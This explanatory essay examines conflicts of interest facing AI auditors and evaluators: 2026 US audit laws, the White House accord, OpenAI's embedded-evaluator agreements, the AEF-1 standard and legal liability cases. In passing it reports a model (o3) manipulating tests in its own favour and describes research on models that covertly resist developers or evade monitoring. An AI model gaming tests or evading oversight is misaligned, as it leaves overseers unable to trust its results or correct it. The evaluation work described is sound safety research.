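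They also mention an alternative to client-paid audits in the EU's Digital Markets Act, a related law that regulates the most powerful technology companies. The Commission can appoint outside auditors to help with its inspections under the Act. The party relying on the audit then selects the auditor, as under random assignment in Gujarat, but only when the Commission decides to inspect.

### The American measures of 2026

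Three American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and the White House reached an agreement with six companies.

| Measure | Start | Who chooses the auditor | Limits on pay and conflicts | Where the findings go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | The developer | Pay can't depend on the result; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Developer publishes a summary and redacted report within 30 days |
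| California SB 813 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The client, if it wants an audit | Market-rate pay that doesn't depend on the result; auditor must be free of the client's control | No duty to publish findings |
| California AB 1405 | Register and ban on unregistered auditors by 1 January 2029 | The client | No job talks with the client during the audit; no interest likely to impair independence | Auditor gives its report to the client |
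| Virginia HB 797 | Study first; a bill is possible in early 2027 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | The developer | None set | Auditor reports to a committee of the developer's board |

None of them takes the choice of auditor away from the client.

### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own plan

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The law applies to developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require an audit. Until the Illinois audits begin, outside examination of the models depends mostly on voluntary agreements between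 developers and evaluators.

Cooley (2026), a law firm, likens the requirement to the EU's platform audits and sees it as a move from making companies describe their safety work to making them show that it operates as intended. The comparison is apt for publication but less so for what the auditor examines. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the auditor assesses "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The main requirement is that the developer write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists topics that the framework must cover, such as how the developer responds to safety incidents and what it does about models that evade oversight inside the company, but the developer decides how demanding its policies on those topics are.

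A developer that keeps modest promises could therefore get a clean report, while one that falls slightly short of ambitious promises could get a critical one. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, so a frank auditor can report on more than whether the company kept its promises. But a clean report would not show that the models are safe, just as the pymetrics audit did not show that the tool was fair in every job.

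The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. This addresses a problem many AI auditors complain about, which is that clients withhold information. But the developer may make auditors work on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or from copying or keeping material. These restrictions are understandable for a company worried about theft of its models, but they would make a back-check difficult, because a second auditor would lack the records needed to reconstruct the first one's reasoning.

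The conflict-of-interest rule clearly bans an auditor from owning shares in the developer and the developer from owning part of the auditor. It doesn't mention consulting work, and it sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how many years an auditor can serve the same client. It also wouldn't cover an investment fund that owned parts of both companies, although KLD gave more generous ratings to companies with which it shared owners. The auditor must describe how it manages conflicts and disclose those of the individuals who worked on the audit, but the law doesn't expressly require it to disclose the firm's other contracts with the developer.

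From 2027, large developers must also file a list of their owners with the state. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which could help officials spot an owner it shares with its auditor. The threshold for publicly traded companies is 50%, so most will have nobody to name.

A developer must post the auditor's report, even an unfavorable one, within 30 days of receiving it and send a copy to a state agency and the attorney general. If it redacts trade secrets or security details, it must, as far as possible, describe what it removed and why. But nothing in the audit rules stops the developer from arguing with the auditor over drafts before it receives the final report. It can also hire a different auditor the next year.

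There will be few companies to audit, so each will be valuable to its auditor. Suppose an auditor's only clients are three frontier developers, each worth the same to it. Warning about one of them raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, and being exposed for false reassurance would drive away one of the other two. Staying silent then makes the auditor more money on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. A large accounting firm would have more business to lose elsewhere, but it would also have more services to sell to the developer.

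The state agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing its ownership statement or not correcting false information in it. The attorney general can seek larger penalties, which Latham & Watkins says can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just large enough for the law to cover, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Publication will probably put more pressure on developers than the fines.

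### California and Virginia: deciding who may audit

California's two new laws, both approved on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to have an audit. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors whose expertise in AI risk the state recognises. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these auditors charge the companies they assess market-rate fees as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must have procedures for withdrawing recognition, for instance over misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest or poor record-keeping.

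Each recognised auditor must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. Outsiders would learn about the auditor from these reports, but not what it found at any company, and a client can keep an unfavourable audit private.

The final version of SB 813 gives audits less legal weight than its first draft did. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the draft would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a recognised body had certified its model, leaving an injured person to prove otherwise. In the final text, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant to an injured person's lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The change avoids the kind of large legal reward that undermines ratings in the model by Opp, Opp and Harris. A smaller reward remains, since a company with a favourable audit will show it to the jury.

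The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of companies' AI controls for compliance with state law must register. Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Audit firms may not punish employees for protected whistleblowing, which could help a junior auditor whose warning was left out of the final report. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because their own board already supervises them.

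According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client only during the audit. It also bars them from auditing if they have any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A strict regulator could apply that rule to a recent employee of the client, but it would be harder to use against an auditor who takes a well-paid job with the client a month after signing a favorable report.

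A register increases what an auditor stands to lose, R + L in the earlier formula, because an auditor who is caught could lose the right to work and not just one client. It does little to raise p, the chance of exposure. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off inaccurate auditors before the trial began, but that power achieved little without back-checks. California's register would be a much stronger deterrent if the agency used its investigative power to repeat a sample of audits.

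Registration fees and paperwork weigh more on a two-person consultancy than on Deloitte, so the register could push the market towards the large firms that Terzis and colleagues worry about. Registration also gives weak auditors an official number to put on their advertisements, and the law requires them to display it. SB 813 tries to limit that effect for its own scheme by requiring the agency to state prominently that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system.

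Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study how the state should license AI auditors and recommend which agency should do it, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones. It argues that auditors will be honest because a single fraud can destroy a firm, as the Enron scandal destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. But Andersen collapsed after its client's bankruptcy and a criminal prosecution, and an AI auditor who approves a weak safety framework may never face anything so visible.

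Illinois will require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" from January 2028, but California's criteria for judging AI auditors aren't due until that same month, and its register isn't due until a year later. The Transparency Coalition notes that the only generally recognised American framework for AI risk is a voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. So the first Illinois auditors will largely have to decide for themselves what a good audit is, in consultation with the developers paying them.

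### The White House accord

The developers may end up writing the standards themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and set up a committee of independent directors to receive all the reports and see that problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards.

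Sending the auditor's report to independent directors is sensible, but Murphy and Sandino's results for boards' pay consultants suggest that it offers less protection than one might expect. The public would not see the report unless the company chose to publish it.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) described its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

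Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise with a thorough examination or with a narrow one by the firm that designed its controls. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent review of their work. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the omissions are clear from the accord's terms.

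The accord also won't exempt anyone from the Illinois audit. A developer can satisfy the Illinois law by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the state has approved it and it requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't require audits. Its signatories left open the possibility of making it law later, but if Congress enacted it in its present form, with no rules on conflicts of interest or publication, it would still fall short of the Illinois requirements.

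## What evaluators of leading AI models negotiate with the companies they examine

The Illinois audits won't begin until 2028, and the White House accord leaves the terms of outside evaluation to the companies. For now, anyone who wants to examine a leading AI developer has to negotiate access. A few specialist groups do this regularly, and several publish the terms they accepted, which show what the developer may withhold, delete or veto.

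OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Across the industry, such testers have mostly worked before a model's release, through an external interface like a customer's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a policy paper of September 2026, argues that this approach misses risks that depend on how developers use their models internally. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to unreleased models, internal documents and some of the staff.

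Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI signed its first agreements two months later.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developer. Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it computes. METR, a non-profit, measures what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studies how models behave.

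| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly resist their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Fee | –, but its usual policy is to ask for the market rate | – | – | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
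| Length | Four months, six staff | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved employees | Model internals | Model snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A few models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Unreleased models | Access to some | – | Access to snapshots from the run | Access to at least one, but no published results on it |
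| Approval of the evaluator's staff | – | – | – | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Appeal | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |
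| Cooling-off period | OpenAI's general rule | OpenAI's general rule | OpenAI's general rule | OpenAI's general rule |

A dash doesn't mean the contract lacks the term. The details for Goodfire and METR come from OpenAI's own description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask for deletions. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's tests missed 5% of deceptive answers from a released model and 30% from an internal one, the public would see only the 5% figure.

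The complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety independently of management. Transluce can also take disputes over access or deletions to that committee. This gives the directors a document that management hasn't edited, which few boards get from an outside advisor. Outsiders don't benefit, though, if the directors read about the 30% and take no action.

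Apollo's terms restrict conversations with OpenAI staff most heavily. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. That rule would discourage employees who want to raise a concern without a manager knowing.

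Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Transluce acknowledged in its own announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

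Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. The difference in duration alone supports that judgment, since Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, while GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months.

The best feature of the agreements is that evaluators may describe their own constraints. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the equivalent right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. This right is valuable because, according to economic theory, readers can treat silence as bad news only if they know that someone has withheld something. Readers learn this from a notice that OpenAI removed evidence, but they still can't tell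 whether it removed a security secret or something embarrassing.

### Why refusing the fee leaves a pressure in place

Evaluators disagree about whether to take the developer's money. Transluce refused payment for this pilot. Apollo Research normally asks for payment, and explains in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a healthy industry should pay evaluators fairly, as older audit industries do, at least until a better mechanism exists. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the result, and it turns down other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. It also removes staff from the evaluation of any developer in which they have a financial interest.

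Neither policy removes access dependence, the evaluator's need for the developer's continued permission. In the earlier trade-off formula, V stood for the profit from a client's future work. V isn't zero for an unpaid evaluator, because access produces the research that attracts donors, recruits and public attention. Suppose an unpaid evaluator raises $6 million a year and would raise only $4 million without access. If a harsh report adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing access, a gentler one is worth $400,000 a year on average. Donors who learned that the evaluator had softened a finding might stop giving altogether. In that case, softening pays only if the chance of exposure is below about 7%.

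Evaluators who took the job because they worry about AI may be swayed less by money than by the wish to keep their access. If they think their presence makes a developer safer, they can decide that a softer report serves the public, since a harsh one might leave nobody watching. Conscience usually restrains advisors who are tempted to mislead, but here it could lead them to do so.

Daily contact with a company may also sway evaluators. In the Pittsburgh experiment, agents paid a flat fee still leaned towards the side they worked for. Nobody has asked embedded evaluators to argue OpenAI's case, but they will spend weeks at its offices, on its devices, hearing its researchers explain why concerns are less serious than they look.

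The timing of the pilots adds to the pressure. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the first six weeks with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be writing up its findings while it negotiates for that later access, which it wants more. During the pilot, OpenAI also decides whether to grant each request for more access. It could answer slowly or narrow the scope without the headlines that shutting out an evaluator would bring.

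Evaluators' dependence on a company for access can affect the terms they accept before there are any findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the agreement, warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence the developer's decisions. Apollo then accepted terms that it said fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, thought OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

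If Apollo had refused the terms, it would have kept its name off a programme it considered inadequate, but it would have learned nothing. It accepted them and criticised the programme publicly, as the contract allowed. Readers of its eventual report will know that the evaluation's scope was narrow, whereas readers of the HireVue and pymetrics publicity had to work out such limits for themselves.

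### A standard for independence

The evaluators have written a standard of their own. AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. METR (2025), whose staff contributed to it, describes its subjects as independence, access and transparency. Evaluators report against a checklist, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. The main rules on independence are short:

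- The company whose system is under evaluation must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- The evaluator must disclose any equity stake that a competitor of that company holds in it.
- The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the company or a direct competitor.

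AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security holes from faults in behaviour. Developers generally get advance notice of a security hole so that they can fix it before attackers hear of it. Transluce handles faults in behaviour differently, and these make up most of the problems it studies. The distinction matters for independence because a developer that could call any embarrassing behaviour a vulnerability could delay publication of the finding.

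In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the standard and traces the forum's members, donors and staff. Bak-Coleman found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that those charities fund evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor and later worked for a charity that funds AI research. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil companies and their investors' charities had the same ties to the groups inspecting them.

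People involved in the forum responded by sending Bak-Coleman a copy of the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) by searching the standard for loopholes.

The most convincing objection concerns jobs. The checklist asks only about simultaneous employment, so an evaluator could truthfully answer "no" a week after leaving the developer or a week before joining it. Scientific journals ask about the past. *PNAS*, for instance, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

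- A member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, a model whose official documentation lists the same person as a contributor.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI.

The standard's general rule already requires evaluators to disclose a pending job offer, which is plainly a potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation, though its checklist doesn't ask about one. METR did disclose the job talks, and Bak-Coleman's evidence for them comes from the disclosure section of METR's own report. But people filling in a form tend to answer the questions on it, and the other two cases suggest that this form doesn't ask enough. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would fix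 most of this. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company and the evaluators have at least recognised the problem. How much a cooling-off period helps depends on its length and on whether it covers talks that begin during the evaluation.

An evaluator who used to work for the company may favor it, but some people leave a company because they distrust it, and they know where to look for problems. Readers can consider both possibilities only if the report discloses the evaluator's history.

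Bak-Coleman also points out that the rule on control mentions only the company under evaluation. A competitor could control the evaluator without breaking the rule, though the evaluator would have to disclose the competitor's shares. Goodfire, for example, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now assesses Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any say over Goodfire. Mowshowitz notes a press report that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An Anthropic shareholder would gain from harsh findings about OpenAI, while owners who might one day sell to OpenAI would gain from pleasing it. Outsiders can't tell which interest is stronger, or whether either affects the work.

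Donors' stakes in developers are harder to deal with, because a gift from someone who merely owns shares in a developer wouldn't count as control under AEF-1. The rule on disclosing relevant conflicts might cover it, but an evaluator can easily believe that a charity's money has nothing to do with its founder's shares. The evidence on raters suggests otherwise, since KLD and Moody's both favoured companies in which their own big shareholders had invested.

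The comparison has limits, because those shareholders owned part of the rater and an evaluator's donors don't own the evaluator. Many donors to AI safety give because they fear the technology, and they may think an alarming report is a better use of their money than a calm one. An evaluator that depends on them could lean towards alarm, like the proxy advisor that sells more research when votes are close. Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but the objection is to the funding structure, not anyone's motives. In its own policy, METR asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman doubts that the evaluators' funding would pass that test.

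Bak-Coleman's last main complaint is that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access. That is true, but requiring evaluators to disclose this hope would add little, because readers can assume that every evaluator of an unreleased model depends on the developer's goodwill. Only someone with the power to compel access could remove the pressure this creates.

### Unwelcome findings and what happened next

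If depending on developers for access strongly influenced evaluators, they would seldom publish anything a developer disliked, and those who did would soon lose access. METR's record with the two companies gives some evidence against both predictions.

In spring 2025 METR complained publicly that it had been given little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also pointed out that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. When METR evaluated GPT-5 a few months later, OpenAI answered a new checklist of questions designed to show whether the test results might be misleading. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called the evaluation a big step forward.

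In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risks of its models and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed and people are bad at judging such things. METR had agreed with an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, so Anthropic couldn't dismiss the criticism as hostility. In October, METR was at Anthropic again, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to NPR, the resulting report raised fears that leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

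OpenAI has also kept working with METR since the complaint about testing time. The two recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and have provisionally agreed to do another test. In November 2026, OpenAI chose METR as an embedded evaluator.

METR has twice published something unwelcome and later received further access, so developers don't always punish bad news. But two cases are too few to show that they rarely do. If each unwelcome statement carried a 30% chance of exclusion, METR would still have avoided exclusion both times in about half of cases. METR is also the best known of these groups, and excluding it would look worse than excluding a newcomer. We also can't tell from these cases which findings evaluators softened, or which critics never received access.

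The developers' influence over wording is easier to document. METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test its gpt-oss models and let OpenAI see the text before publication. METR kept its conclusions but made one material cut at OpenAI's request. The deleted passage compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft to discuss how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice that it set clear criteria for its risk thresholds. OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. The deletion removed evidence about whether the company had acted on a recommendation, and readers know about the cut only because METR disclosed it in a footnote.

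METR accepted a similar restriction for a wider study of several companies, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and METR wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could use in the public version. This is looser than the outright ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models, but a company could still withhold the facts behind an awkward conclusion.

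### How these evaluators differ from ordinary consultancies

Most AI ethics advisors write for the client, who decides whether anyone else sees the report. Evaluators of leading models generally work on the understanding that they will publish, and they bargain hardest over what they may publish. Several are non-profits that don't sell certification. A developer can still cite their involvement as a sign of responsibility, but it can't easily claim to have passed, because the evaluators don't issue a pass.

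Goodfire comes closest to the ordinary pattern. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research also sells a monitoring product called Watcher, which gives it a reason to report that a developer's monitoring is weak. That incentive works against reassuring the developer, though selling Watcher creates another conflict of interest if the developer becomes a customer.

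Evaluators also have far fewer companies to work with than consultancies do. A consultancy with 100 clients loses 1% of its work when one leaves, while an evaluator of the most advanced models might have only five developers to choose from. If one of them excludes the evaluator, it loses access to a fifth of its field, and no other company can supply that developer's models. Evaluators do have some leverage, because few groups have the skill to replace them.

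A second evaluator normally protects readers by checking the first one's work, but evaluators' closeness to each other weakens that protection. If both hire from the same circle, take money from the same donors and use methods from the same papers, they will probably miss some of the same things, and a second clean report would add little.

A shared outlook also affects which risks anyone examines. All four OpenAI pilots concern how models behave in training and internal use, and whether the company would notice misbehaviour. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a member of the forum, has warned that outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. The pilot reports, however candid, offer little to a job applicant rejected by a biased tool or a lonely teenager who depends on a chatbot.

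## Holding advisors liable for wrong findings

An advisor who wrongly clears an AI system may have to pay damages to the people who relied on the finding. In the earlier trade-off formula, damages are one of the costs that can make honesty the more profitable choice. Their effect depends on who may sue and what the advisor's contract allows.

### Who can sue

The client has the simplest claim, because its contract normally obliges the advisor to use reasonable skill and care. It can sue if the advisor misses a fault that a competent one would have found. But a client that wanted a favourable report to show its customers has little reason to sue over one. The advisor is more likely to be sued when someone new, such as a buyer or a liquidator, takes over the client.

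A party that relies on an advisor's findings usually has no contract with the advisor, so it has to sue for negligent misstatement. It must show that the advisor was careless and that it lost money by trusting the findings. Benjamin Cardozo, a New York judge, wrote the opinions in two early cases that ended differently. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The weighers overstated it, and the buyer overpaid. The court made them repay the difference because they knew the buyer would use their certificate to set the price.

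In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) refused to go further. An accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. It supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders but not which ones. One lender, Ultramares, lost its money and sued. A lower court sided with the lender by relying on *Glanzer*, according to a law review note of the time, *Liability of Accountants to Third Parties for Negligence and Deceit*. Cardozo feared that a single slip could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" (quoted in EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*). Lenders could still sue for fraud.

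Many American states have since relaxed the rule a little by following the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1977 summary of the law. Under it, advisors owe a duty of care to a limited group of people they know their client intends to inform. New York still requires some dealings that link the advisor to whoever relied on the findings.

England's highest court accepted claims for negligent misstatement in 1963, in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, and narrowed them in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in a company whose audited accounts overstated its profits. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law requires company audits so that shareholders can supervise managers, and Caparo had used the accounts to decide on an investment.

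Suppose an advisor miscalculates the bias figures for a hiring tool. If the vendor commissioned the report for one named employer, that employer is in much the same position as the buyer of the beans in Glanzer. Employers who find the report on the vendor's website are closer to the lender in Ultramares. Rejected applicants have the weakest claim, since they never saw the report and so did not rely on it.

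### How contracts remove the threat

The claimant in *Hedley Byrne*, an advertising agency, still lost. It had asked a bank whether one of the bank's customers was creditworthy. The bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility", and that disclaimer was enough to defeat the claim.

Consulting contracts often cap the advisor's total damages at the fees paid, restrict the report to the client's own use, and require the client to cover the cost if an outsider sues. Suppose a vendor pays $60,000 for an audit that misses a fault, and the fault costs the vendor $3 million. Under such a cap, the advisor would owe the vendor at most $60,000, or 2% of the loss. If an employer using the vendor's product sued the advisor, the vendor would cover that cost under the same contract.

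Company auditors in Britain have a standard public disclaimer stating that they "do not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than the company" and its shareholders as a body. The accountants' body ICAEW recommended the disclaimer in 2003, after a Scottish court let a bank pursue a claim against its borrower's auditors.

Clauses that limit an advisor's liability generally don't protect one who commits fraud. British company law also voids a cap on an auditor's liability unless shareholders approve it, though that rule doesn't cover AI audits. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor hired by a mortgage lender missed unsupported chimneys in a modest house, and the chimneys later collapsed. The buyer had paid for the valuation and relied on it. England's highest court struck down the surveyor's disclaimer as unreasonable because people buying cheap homes can't easily afford a second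 survey. A small employer might persuade a court with the same argument, but a bank with its own technical staff probably couldn't.

### The councils that bought top-rated notes

In late 2006, twelve local councils in the Australian state of New South Wales bought the Rembrandt notes, a complicated investment that the bank ABN Amro had arranged and S&P had rated AAA, its highest grade. In less than two years, the notes lost more than 90% of the A$17 million invested.

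The Federal Court found S&P liable in 2012, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld the ruling in 2014. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) explains why. S&P had assumed much lower volatility for the notes than it should have, and it conceded on appeal that the rating was flawed. It knew that investors would rely on the rating, which was the only information available on the notes' creditworthiness, and the councils had no means of checking it. The court also held that S&P knew it had no reasonable grounds for the rating. ABN Amro had improperly influenced S&P and given it misleading information.

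The judges also answered Cardozo's worry about unlimited liability. S&P didn't know the councils' names, but it knew that the people at risk were investors in the Rembrandt notes, how large the issue was, and that the notes would run for ten years. The court split the loss equally among S&P, ABN Amro and a third defendant, which put S&P's share at about A$5 million. The third defendant was a reseller that had sold the notes to the councils, according to Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment*.

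After the 2012 ruling, the law firm CMS suggested in *Australian Court orders rating agency to pay damages for misleading investors* that raters might no longer be able to use disclaimers to avoid liability, but it doubted that English courts would follow the ruling. After the appeal, CMS thought, in *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*, that investors who could assess the risk themselves, or pay someone who could, would find it much harder to establish a duty of care.

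Employers without technical staff who buy a hiring tool on the strength of its audit resemble the councils in the S&P case. The advisor could also identify the vendor's customers as a group in advance. But the court held S&P responsible only for its opinion on credit risk, the one thing it had undertaken to judge. An advisor who accurately answers a narrow question would be hard to sue for failing to ask a wider one, so liability gives advisors a reason to narrow their reports.

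### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. European law required a notified body, a private certifier that governments approve, to check them, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the implant's design in 2004. It also inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*.

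In March 2010, French regulators found that PIP had filled many implants with a cheap, unapproved gel, a practice that began in October 2002. PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants worldwide, with an estimated 400,000 victims. The company went into liquidation the same month, so TÜV was the obvious party left to sue.

The French courts took 13 years to settle whether TÜV was at fault. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled in 2015 that it had "fulfilled its obligations" (DW, *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants*, 2015). France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021 the Aix court ruled against TÜV in another group of claims, the first time an appeal court had done so (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021).

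Meanwhile, the European Union's top court held in 2017 that a notified body, as the certifier is called, doesn't generally have to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But it must take all the necessary steps once there are signs that a device may break the rules.

In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, reviewed the 2021 decision and accepted that PIP's purchasing records contained an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. It hid its purchases of the unapproved gel but never falsified its records of the approved one, and TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. A surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.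 Asking the approved gel's supplier how much it had delivered would also have exposed it.

TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland points out that the criminal courts had recognised it as a victim of PIP's "large-scale and particularly sophisticated fraud", and argues that its job was to verify procedures, not to test implants. Its lawyers also told the court that the reported rupture rate of PIP's implants had stayed near 0.04%, in line with other makers' implants, until late 2009. The fraud was real, but the court found that TÜV had also been careless.

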